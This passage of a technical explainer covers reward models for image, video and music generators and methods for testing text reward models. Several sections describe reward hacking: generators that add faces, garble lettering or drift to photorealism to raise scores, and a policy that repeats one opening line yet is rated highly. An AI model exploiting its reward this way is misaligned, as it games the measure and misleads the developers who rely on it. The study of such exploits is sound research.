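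Some of the remaining disagreement is between people. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, had participants rank four images for each of several loosely worded prompts, and different people often chose different images. CLIPScore, the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 correctly predicted individual choices 36% to 52% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 75 participants' records, but none of the scorers was clearly better than guessing.

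### How preference training weakens a scorer's eye

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored close to chance on position. Su and colleagues argue that preference data causes part of the problem, even when the starting model is good. Two pictures for the same prompt usually differ in style and polish as well as correctness, so a model can predict most choices from polish alone.

They support this by comparing HPSv3, which averages 76.5% on their tests of visual understanding, with an untrained Qwen2.5-VL, which averages 89.4%. But Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on the older Qwen2-VL, so some of that gap may come from the starting model. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment, in which a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 85.4% untrained and 78.4% after training on ImageReward's preference pairs. Changing fewer of the weights, or averaging the trained weights with the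 originals, did not solve the problem.

Their remedy is to add pairs that share an image and differ in the prompt. Suppose the score for prompt x and image y is

$$r(x, y) = a(y) + m(x, y)$$

where a(y) is the image's average score over all prompts, which reflects its general appeal, and m(x, y) is what depends on the match. For an ordinary pair, the gap in scores includes the difference in appeal between the two images. For one image with a correct caption x_c and a wrong one x_w, the gap is

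$$r(x_c, y) - r(x_w, y) = m(x_c, y) - m(x_w, y)$$

The appeal cancels, so the model can lower its loss only by getting better at matching.

Such pairs can be made without new annotators. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 from existing collections of labelled pictures, for example by changing a count by one or swapping "left" and "right". With these pairs as 24% of the training data, the average score on visual understanding recovered to 85.3%, while agreement with people on ImageReward's pairs stayed at 66.3%.

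The difference was much larger when the scorers were used to train a generator. The GenEval benchmark checks whether images show the right objects, colours, counts and positions. Between steps 10 and 50 of training with the preference-only scorer, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% to 39%. With the mixed scorer, it reached 61.5%. For a developer who already has preference pairs, adding captioned pairs is one of the easiest improvements to make.

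### Vision-language judges and their rubrics

A vision-language model can also judge images from instructions alone. On the image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark for such scorers, HPSv3 agreed with the labels 60.2% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 65.8% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%. On another test, GenAI-Bench, HPSv3 scored 70.8% and GPT-4.1 60.5%. A trained scorer may therefore beat a general judge only on familiar prompts.

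Rubrics can narrow the difference between a judge's taste and people's. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn a single list of criteria for all prompts from just 256 preference pairs:

1. A vision-language model looks at each pair, explains why people might have preferred the winner, and turns the explanation into general criteria.
2. A judge checks every image against every criterion. The probability it gives to "yes" is the image's score on that criterion.
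3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict people's choices from the differences in these scores. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes useless or repeated criteria to zero, and the researchers drop those.
4. The model studies pairs that the weighted list still ranks wrongly and proposes new criteria, and the process repeats.

The final reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores. The developer can read the list and see why an image scored badly, which is impossible with HPSv3. But a fixed list can cover the two apples only through a general criterion about counts.

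In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead train a judge to write a new rubric for each case. Their Thinking Reward Model, built from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, takes a prompt and an image and writes yes-or-no questions about prompt match, visual quality and aesthetics. It then answers them, sums up each group and gives a score. For edited images, it replaces the aesthetics questions with ones about whether the edit left the rest of the image unchanged.

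The model first learned from about 48,000 cases in which experts had checked another model's rubrics and scores. It then trained on 4,000 preference pairs. The researchers first tried a Bradley-Terry reward for this stage, but that reward always increases with the gap between the two images' scores, so scores drifted to the two ends of the scale. In the replacement, the model scores both images several times, and each score gets a reward of 1 if it falls on the correct side of the other image's average by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the rejected image averages 0.60 and the margin is 0.05, a score of 0.63 for the preferred image gets 0, while 0.70 and 0.95 both get 1, so widening the gap beyond the margin brings no extra reward.

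### Does written reasoning help?

As of November 2026, the evidence doesn't show that written reasoning improves image scorers in general. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) tested three models with reasoning on and off as they rated the creativity of drawings and AI-generated images. Turning reasoning on raised the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.012 and lowered it by as much as 0.075. For two of the models, it made almost no difference on either set of images.

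Su and colleagues tested a trained reasoning scorer, UnifiedReward-Think, on ImageReward's pairs. It agreed with people 53.6% of the time, below both CLIP (57.1%) and the version of UnifiedReward without long reasoning (60.0%). The test put UnifiedReward-Think at a disadvantage, because it had learned only to compare two images side by side and here had to rate one at a time. Still, the result suggests that a scorer trained only on comparisons may work poorly as a reward for single images.

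The Thinking Reward Model looks more promising. Training raised the Qwen3.5 model's score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 59.4% to 67.9%, more than seven points above HPSv3. These figures exclude pairs that the model scored as ties. But the training also used expert-checked scores and preference pairs, so we can't tell from the gain how much the written rubric contributed.

For text, reasoning helped most when the judge had a problem to work out. I expect the same here. Writing down how many apples it sees can help a judge, but writing about an image's creativity gives it nothing to check. I'd test any image judge with and without reasoning on a few hundred labelled pairs before paying for the extra tokens.

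### What generators do when pushed on one score

Scorers with similar accuracy can lead a generator to opposite visual styles. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills a blank region of a picture. They generated 16 versions of each picture, paired the versions a scorer rated highest and lowest, and trained on these pairs with DPO. In their sample images, training with HPSv2 led to bright light, vivid colours and a lot of detail, while training with PickScore led to dim light, muted colours and simple compositions.

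This helped some generators but not others. These are GPT-4's average ratings of the pictures before and after training, on the larger of two tests.

| Source of the preference pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average ranking of all the scorers | 82.2 | 84.6 |

Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures too vibrant, but it improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer ones. As the researchers added training data, HPSv2's scores kept rising, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. For both generators, averaging the scorers' rankings worked nearly as well as using the better scorer, so averaging is a sensible choice when nobody knows whether a generator's pictures are already vibrant.

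These descriptions of colour come from looking at samples, and they don't always hold. Ma and colleagues used several scorers to pick the best image in repeated rounds of refinement, and the images PickScore chose were oversaturated, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues saw. A developer therefore has to compare images from before and after training, and can't look up a scorer's bias and correct for it in advance.

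HPSv3 also has biases. In experiments by Su and colleagues, a generator trained with HPSv3 as its reward was asked for a flat vector logo on a white background and produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. Kao and colleagues asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training with HPSv3, the generator added a person to the image and still got a high score. People like pictures of attractive faces, so adding a face is an easy way to raise the score.

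### Combining votes with rubrics

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (October 2026) tested a four-component reward built to prevent such trades. Most of them work at Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena and also collects blind votes on generated images.

The first is a preference score. The Arena reward model learned from about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators. It is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model that outputs a single number. The researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts before training it for one pass with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also slightly altered each training image's brightness, contrast and colour and added noise, so that the scorer would rely less on such surface features.

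The second measures faithfulness with a checklist of about 18 questions per prompt. The questions depend on one another. If the picture has no jug, for example, the question about the jug's colour counts as failed without being asked, so a picture can't earn points for details of an object it doesn't contain.

The third checklist penalises unrequested additions, because a generator can pass the faithfulness checklist by adding extra objects. Its questions are phrased so that "yes" means the picture complies, such as whether the picture is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request. It applies only to the 31% of prompts that a language model classed as strict, such as those specifying "no background", and not to prompts that leave room for invention, such as "cat in red moccasins".

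The last component checks for exploits that the researchers had already seen. They trained a generator on the first three components, examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring problems, garbled lettering and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style. A judge can spot garbled lettering in a single picture, but it detects drift towards realism by comparing the picture with one from the untrained generator, in both orders.

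The researchers normalise each of the first three scores by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then add them with equal weights. If a detector finds an exploit, the preference score z becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - \max(z, 0)$$

When a detector finds a defect, a positive preference score becomes 0 and a negative one stays as it is. For example, a picture that scores 1.5 on preference, 0.4 on faithfulness and 0.2 on additions has a total of 2.1, which drops to 0.6 if it contains garbled lettering. Pictures without defects get no bonus, so the policy can't gain points by satisfying the detectors.

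The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained version of FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter open generator, to the original on 1,000 prompts. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus additions on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
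| All four components | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training on either score alone did not improve the generator and usually made it worse. With only the preference score, the pictures stayed attractive but left out more and more of what the prompt requested. They lost detail and the requested style when the generator was trained only on faithfulness.

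The results also depended on how the researchers combined the scores. Applying the penalty for additions to every prompt lowered the Gemini result from 64.2% to 60.5%. Rewarding pictures that passed the detectors, instead of cancelling the preference scores of those that failed, lowered it from 63.5% to 52.6%. The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they increased wins for clean lettering and faithfulness. Averaging the two models' weights then kept some of each model's strengths.

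Training the reward model on more votes helped, but with diminishing returns. The first three components gave a win rate of 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

The AI judges' figures probably overstate the improvement, because the researchers used Gemini's verdicts on the same 1,000 prompts to choose which saved version of each model to report. Blind votes on Arena's site are better evidence. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 Elo points, so it would win about 60% of comparisons with the original model. The version without detectors or averaging reached 1,190, and the 12-point difference is within the margin of error. Ideogram-4, already the best open generator on the site, rose by about 20 points after training on the first three components and an extra reward for correct lettering, so it would win about 53% of comparisons with the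 original.

The voters came from the same site as the reward model's training data, so the gains may be smaller for users with other tastes. Each result also comes from a single training run. The study still supports starting with a preference score and a checklist, training briefly, examining the failures, and only then writing detectors for them.

### Video

A video can have faulty motion even when every frame looks good, such as when a walking man's legs pass through each other. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VideoReward, a model that gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. It was trained on about 182,000 comparisons of clips from 12 generators, in which annotators judged each of the three qualities and could declare a tie.

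The researchers kept the ties by using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. With scores r_A and r_B and a constant θ greater than 1, the chance that clip A wins is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

The formula for the chance that B wins is the same with the two clips swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If θ is 5 and the scores are equal, each clip has a one in six chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is two thirds. Training on ties therefore pulls the scores of similar clips together. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would have to drop tied pairs or pick a winner arbitrarily.

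The order of the input also prevents the scores for visual and motion quality from depending on the prompt. The model processes the input from left to right, and it produces these two scores at special tokens placed after the video but before the prompt. Only the score for how well the video matches the prompt comes after the prompt.

### Music

In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues at Google trained MusicLM, a model that generates music from text, with the same mixture of signals that developers of image models use. They scored how well the audio matched the prompt by measuring the similarity between vectors for the audio and the text, as CLIP does for pictures. They scored sound quality with a model trained to predict the average rating, from 1 to 5, that listeners would give a 20-second clip. They also collected 300,000 pairwise choices from people using MusicLM and trained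 a reward model on them.

Listeners preferred the version trained on prompt match and sound quality to the original MusicLM. They also preferred the version trained on users' choices to the original. A version that combined the two approaches did best. Prompt match and sound quality explained only part of what listeners liked, so a developer who can measure both still needs to ask people which piece they prefer, as with pictures.

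## Testing a reward model before relying on it

A developer who has trained or downloaded a text scorer needs to know whether it ranks outputs as people would, how far to trust the size of its scores, and whether a policy trained on it will improve. Testing it on preference pairs kept out of training takes the least work, and briefly training a policy on it is the most informative. Public benchmarks fall somewhere between the two. They are good for identifying bad scorers but poor for choosing between two decent ones.

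### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the preferred output the higher score. No scorer can reach 100%, because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, a scorer does best by picking the first, which matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time.

The agreement rate between labellers gives a range for the best possible accuracy. If a share m of people take the majority side on a pair, two people agree on it with probability m² + (1 − m)². When two labellers agree on a fraction a of all pairs, the highest accuracy any scorer could reach lies between

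$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting their choices was between about 73% and 84%. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper one if every pair is equally contentious. InstructGPT's reward model scored 69.6% on labellers it had not learned from, which is somewhere between 3 and 14 points below the limit. Collecting several labels for each of a few hundred test pairs narrows this range.

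The limit on accuracy also depends on what labellers are asked to judge. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people labelled each pair, in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Labellers took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when judging overall quality, but agreed completely on 87% when judging harmlessness. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be respectable for overall quality but poor for harmlessness.

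A single figure can also hide a dangerous failure. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs about health, and in 50 of them one answer could lead to an overdose. These two invented scorers have the same accuracy:

| Pairs | Scorer A | Scorer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 950 ordinary pairs | 665 right (70%) | 695 right (73%) |
| 50 overdose pairs | 35 right (70%) | 5 right (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 700 right (70%) | 700 right (70%) |

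Scorer B gives the dangerous answer a higher score nine times out of ten, so using it to select outputs makes dangerous outputs more common. If one answer in 20 contains the mistake and the developer samples 16 answers per prompt, 56% of prompts will have at least one dangerous answer that scorer B could select.

Fifty pairs of this kind are too few to measure a reward model's accuracy precisely. If the model gets 35 of 50 right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be 60% or 80%. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be 2.3 points. Ordinary traffic rarely contains that many such pairs, so someone usually has to write them.

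### Calibration

A scorer is calibrated if its predicted preference rates match the observed ones. The table below, also invented, groups 1,000 held-out pairs by the Bradley-Terry model's predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and shows how often they did.

| Pairs | Average prediction | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 55% | 54% |
| 200 | 65% | 61% |
| 200 | 75% | 69% |
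| 200 | 85% | 78% |
| 200 | 95% | 88% |

The scorer is right 70% of the time, but its scores imply an accuracy of 75%. Multiplying every score by 0.7 shrinks the gaps between scores and brings all five predictions within one percentage point of the observed rates. The developer should choose the factor using half of the pairs and check it on the other half.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change accuracy or which of several outputs scores highest, but in training it acts like a change in β, here from 0.2 to about 0.29. A single factor also can't correct a scorer that is overconfident about code and underconfident about poetry, so a separate table for each kind of prompt is useful.

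A related test is whether accuracy rises when the scorer abstains on the most uncertain pairs. Wang and colleagues built a scorer that samples many possible scores for each answer, and measured uncertainty by how often the sampled scores disagreed about the winner. Setting aside the most uncertain 30% of helpfulness pairs raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. On a test of picking correct programs, the same step raised accuracy only from 69.4% to 70.4%. A developer who plans to send uncertain cases to human reviewers should check that those are the cases the scorer tends to get wrong.

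### RewardBench 2

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its prompts and answer pairs come from existing tests, some of which developers also use to assess finished policies. By early 2025, the leading reward models scored 95% or more.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased messages that people had sent to chatbots. The answers come from 20 language models or from people. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The last two columns show results for the leading scalar model and the best general chat model in their tests.

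| Domain | Prompts | The wrong answers | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Reach a wrong result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Comply when they should decline | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
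| Ties | 102 | Are wrong, alongside several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The method of checking answers varies by domain. A program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, two language models must agree on factual errors, and the researchers checked every maths and safety item by hand. In the safety items, the correct answer is always the one that refuses, so a reward model that favours every refusal would get full marks. Developers therefore also need pairs in which refusing is wrong.

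Ties covers questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the scorer passes both parts. If "green" scores 1.2 instead, the scorer still passes the first part but fails the second, and a policy trained on it would learn to answer "red" every time.

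The overall score weights the six domains equally, so one Ties item counts nearly five times as much as one Focus item. Scores for the smaller domains are also imprecise. For example, Skywork's score of 66.3 for precise instructions has a standard error of 3.7 points.

Leading scorers do about 20 points worse on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of that drop comes from the format, in which a scorer must usually rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If it ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, with independent errors, it ranks it above all three only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Researchers sometimes change the format, which makes their scores not directly comparable with official ones. For example, *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way item into three pairs, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties domain.

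Skywork's 84.1 is still a strong score. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a comparison from June, it beat the 82.3 scored by a 32-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics drawn from HelpSteer3. The general chat models in Malik and colleagues' table are several generations old, though, and current ones would probably do better.

### Style and rewording

A scorer can do well on a benchmark by recognising the style of good answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. One scorer gave 4.48 to a correct description and 4.47 to the same text with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong description.

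RM-Bench has a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Each version of the right answer is compared with each version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer does in the three "hard" ones. The reward model with the best average in 2024 chose the right answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons but only 46.6% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

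*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a newer Skywork reward model gets 93.5% on the hard comparisons. Other reward models can still do poorly on them. For the same study, researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on an older public preference set, and it got only 42.4%.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or surrounding the text with quotation marks. They noticed that every correct maths solution in RewardBench gives its final answer in a box, while every wrong one gives it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one scorer's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent skill at maths had come from recognising the format. The most accurate of seven scalar models also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes,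 so the original ranking was unreliable too.

Anyone can run this kind of test on their own pairs, without new labels, by paraphrasing both answers and counting how often the higher-scoring answer changes.

Specialised work needs specialised tests. Images and personal preferences have their own benchmarks, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) has scorers rank two to four long research reports. For judges of whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, *OSReward* (2026) describes about 90% accuracy as a common working bar for use in training. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 89.7%. Another judge took the lead under balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. (If 80% of attempts fail, a judge that always answers "failed" has 80% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.)

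### Does a good test score predict a good policy?

A threshold like 90% is useful only if accuracy predicts how well the scorer works in use. It does so fairly well for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 scorers each choose among 16 answers per prompt, on seven tests including maths, code and factual questions. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the scorers' RewardBench 2 scores. But the scorers ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark is less reliable for comparing two scorers that are only a few points apart.

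In training, the scorer's model family also matters, as the earlier experiments with a Tulu policy showed. The table gives five of the 17 scorers from those experiments. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their scores can be compared only within a column.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
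| Built from Llama, both preference sets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built from Tulu, both preference sets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built from Tulu, Skywork preferences only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built from Tulu, Tulu preferences, high learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based scorer was the best of the 17 at picking answers, but the best policy was trained with a scorer that was 17 points lower on the benchmark. The prompts used to collect the preferences matter as well as the model family. The Tulu-based scorer trained only on the Skywork preferences, whose prompts differ from those used to train the policy, gave a result in between.

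Malik and colleagues don't report an overall correlation between benchmark scores and training results, but their figures give about 0.72 across all 17 scorers. Without the scorer in the last row, it falls to 0.21. Among the nine decent scorers that matched the policy in both family and prompts, the correlation is slightly negative, and their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark can therefore help a developer avoid a broken scorer, but here it didn't predict training results among scorers above about 50. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a top scorer's recipe instead of downloading the scorer.

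Other benchmarks show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after training, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. But they tested only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

### When the more accurate judge trains a worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, contains a larger comparison using short stories. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as preferred. They then used this reference judge to label about 22,000 other pairs, and trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Some of the smaller judges wrote only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

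The researchers then used each judge to train a policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO updated the policy to favor the winner before it wrote the next pair. The researchers saved sample stories every ten steps, and the reference judge compared them to give each stage of training an Elo rating.

On held-out pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size. But when the judges were used for training, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. In each setting, the two judges were the same size and trained policies of the same size. The exception was the smallest policy, where the reasoning judge led by 35 Elo points. Across all eight settings, the policies trained with verdict-only judges led by an average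 of 126 points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. In five settings, their lead was larger than chance variation in the comparisons could explain.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced a better policy.

This may be partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time can push a policy in different directions if they are wrong about different pairs. Also, the held-out pairs were stories written by people, while in training the judges compared stories from a policy that kept changing.

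The researchers warn that their reference is itself a learned model. It comes from the same Qwen3 family as the smaller judges and gives only verdicts, so it may favor the same stories as the verdict-only judges. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, and it chose the verdict-only side in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not be what caused the worse results. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak began with the same line. The reference judge still rated them highly, but a human reader would probably have noticed the repetition within a few stories.

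So the study is weak evidence against reasoning judges, but it better supports testing any judge in a training run and having someone outside that run read the results.

### The spread of scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the spread of a reward model's scores as another property that accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a middling or a bad answer. One reward model scores them 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another, on the same overall scale, scores them 3, 0 and 1. The first has perfect accuracy, while the second ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. But training on the second raises the good answer's probability much faster, because it scores that answer well above the other two.

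The reason lies in how reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. Leaving out the drift penalty, the average reward for a prompt changes with the policy's weights θ as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where r̄(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt. If all the outputs the policy is likely to write score close to that average, every term is small and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Rescaling all the scores is no cure if the scorer spends most of its range on outputs the policy never writes.

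One experiment tested whether more accurate reward models improve a policy faster. It used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated an existing reward model as the ground truth. Five other reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. A sixth ranked every answer exactly as the ground truth did, but its scores were closer together. This perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training on the ground truth was slower than training on one of the imperfect models. Over a longer run, though, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

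After one pass, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of scorers, one of them designed to demonstrate the effect, so the exact values mean little. In a second experiment, with public scorers, the one with the widest spread was also inaccurate. Training against it raised its scores the most but didn't produce the best policy. A scorer needs both accuracy and a wide spread, and since the spread depends on what the policy tends to write, the best scorer for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

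The same experiments show why the test pairs should come from the policy. A scorer trained only on other models' outputs was right on 76.2% of pairs from those models but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. A scorer trained only on the policy's outputs was right on 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. A public benchmark would have ranked the first scorer higher, but Razin and colleagues found that scorers with its pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training policies.

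None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate scorer is always the best choice. That helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n results much better than training results.

### A checklist

1. Write down what the scorer is for and which mistakes would be unacceptable. Collect a few hundred pairs for each of those mistakes, including needless refusals.
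2. Keep test prompts, and ideally the users who wrote them, out of the training data. Get several labels for some of the pairs and work out the best possible accuracy.
3. Report accuracy for each kind of prompt with its standard error. If the result is well above the limit, look for test pairs that leaked into training.
4. Compare predicted and observed preference rates, and rescale the scores if necessary.
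5. Paraphrase, reformat and lengthen answers, and count how often the winner changes. Audit separately for any particular bias that would matter in the product.
6. Run one public benchmark under its official rules. Reject a scorer that does badly, but don't choose between good ones on a difference of a few points.
7. Sample eight or more outputs per prompt from the policy that the scorer will train or select from. Have people label some pairs, then measure both the accuracy and the spread of scores within each prompt.
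8. If the scorer is for training, do a short run with two or three candidates, including an earlier saved version and one built from the policy's own model family. Have people compare the resulting policies without knowing which is which, and read a few dozen outputs from each in a row.
9. Repeat the seventh step whenever the policy has changed substantially.

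## Using the score, and how far to push it

A scorer that does well in those tests still makes mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on how strongly a developer optimizes for its scores. Filtering existing outputs is usually the weakest form of optimization. Picking the best of several new outputs is stronger, and reinforcement learning can be much stronger than either. All three shift probability from the reference model's low-scoring outputs to its high-scoring ones, so KL divergence from the reference model roughly measures the strength of optimization for all of them.

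### Filtering and best-of-n sampling

Developers often score a pool of outputs, keep the best and train a model to imitate them. If they keep the top fraction f, each surviving output becomes 1/f times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log(1/f). Dropping the worst tenth gives a divergence of 0.11 nats, while keeping only the top tenth gives 2.3. Dropping the worst tenth is also safer because terrible outputs are easier to recognise than excellent ones. Developers should rank outputs within each prompt, because Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts.

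Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training, but each answer takes n times as much generation, plus n runs of the scorer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower than a particular one. A single sample is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1. The best of n lands at u only if the other n − 1 samples fall below it, and any of the n could be the best, so selection makes that output nu^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives

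$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, the same as keeping the top 16% of a pool. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie, and the divergence is smaller if the model often produces the same output. Doubling n doubles the compute and adds at most 0.69 nats, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference model. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

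### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Filtering and best-of-n can only select from outputs a model has already written. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so an output that the reference model would write once in a million tries can become the usual answer. Lambert calls reinforcement learning a very strong optimiser that extracts every possible increase in reward. The drift penalty limits this by lowering the score of outputs that the reference model would be unlikely to write.

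As explained for DPO, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a vague answer 70% of the time, a clear one 25% of the time and a long, confident one 5% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.1, and multiplying the probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing these by their sum, 2.38, gives the third row of this table.

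| Policy | Vague answer | Clear answer | Long answer | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.37 |

Halving β squares every multiplier, so the long answer's multiplier rises from 20 to 403. This makes the result very sensitive to β when a few outputs have unusually high scores. With β at 0.2, an output that starts at one in a million needs a score only about 2.8 points above the ordinary answers to become as common as they are. Training will make it that common despite the penalty, even if the score is a mistake.

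### When a higher score means a worse output

Picking the output with the highest score can improve quality even when the score is imperfect. Suppose score and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in score and 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06, above it in true quality, so the developer gets 60% of the apparent gain.

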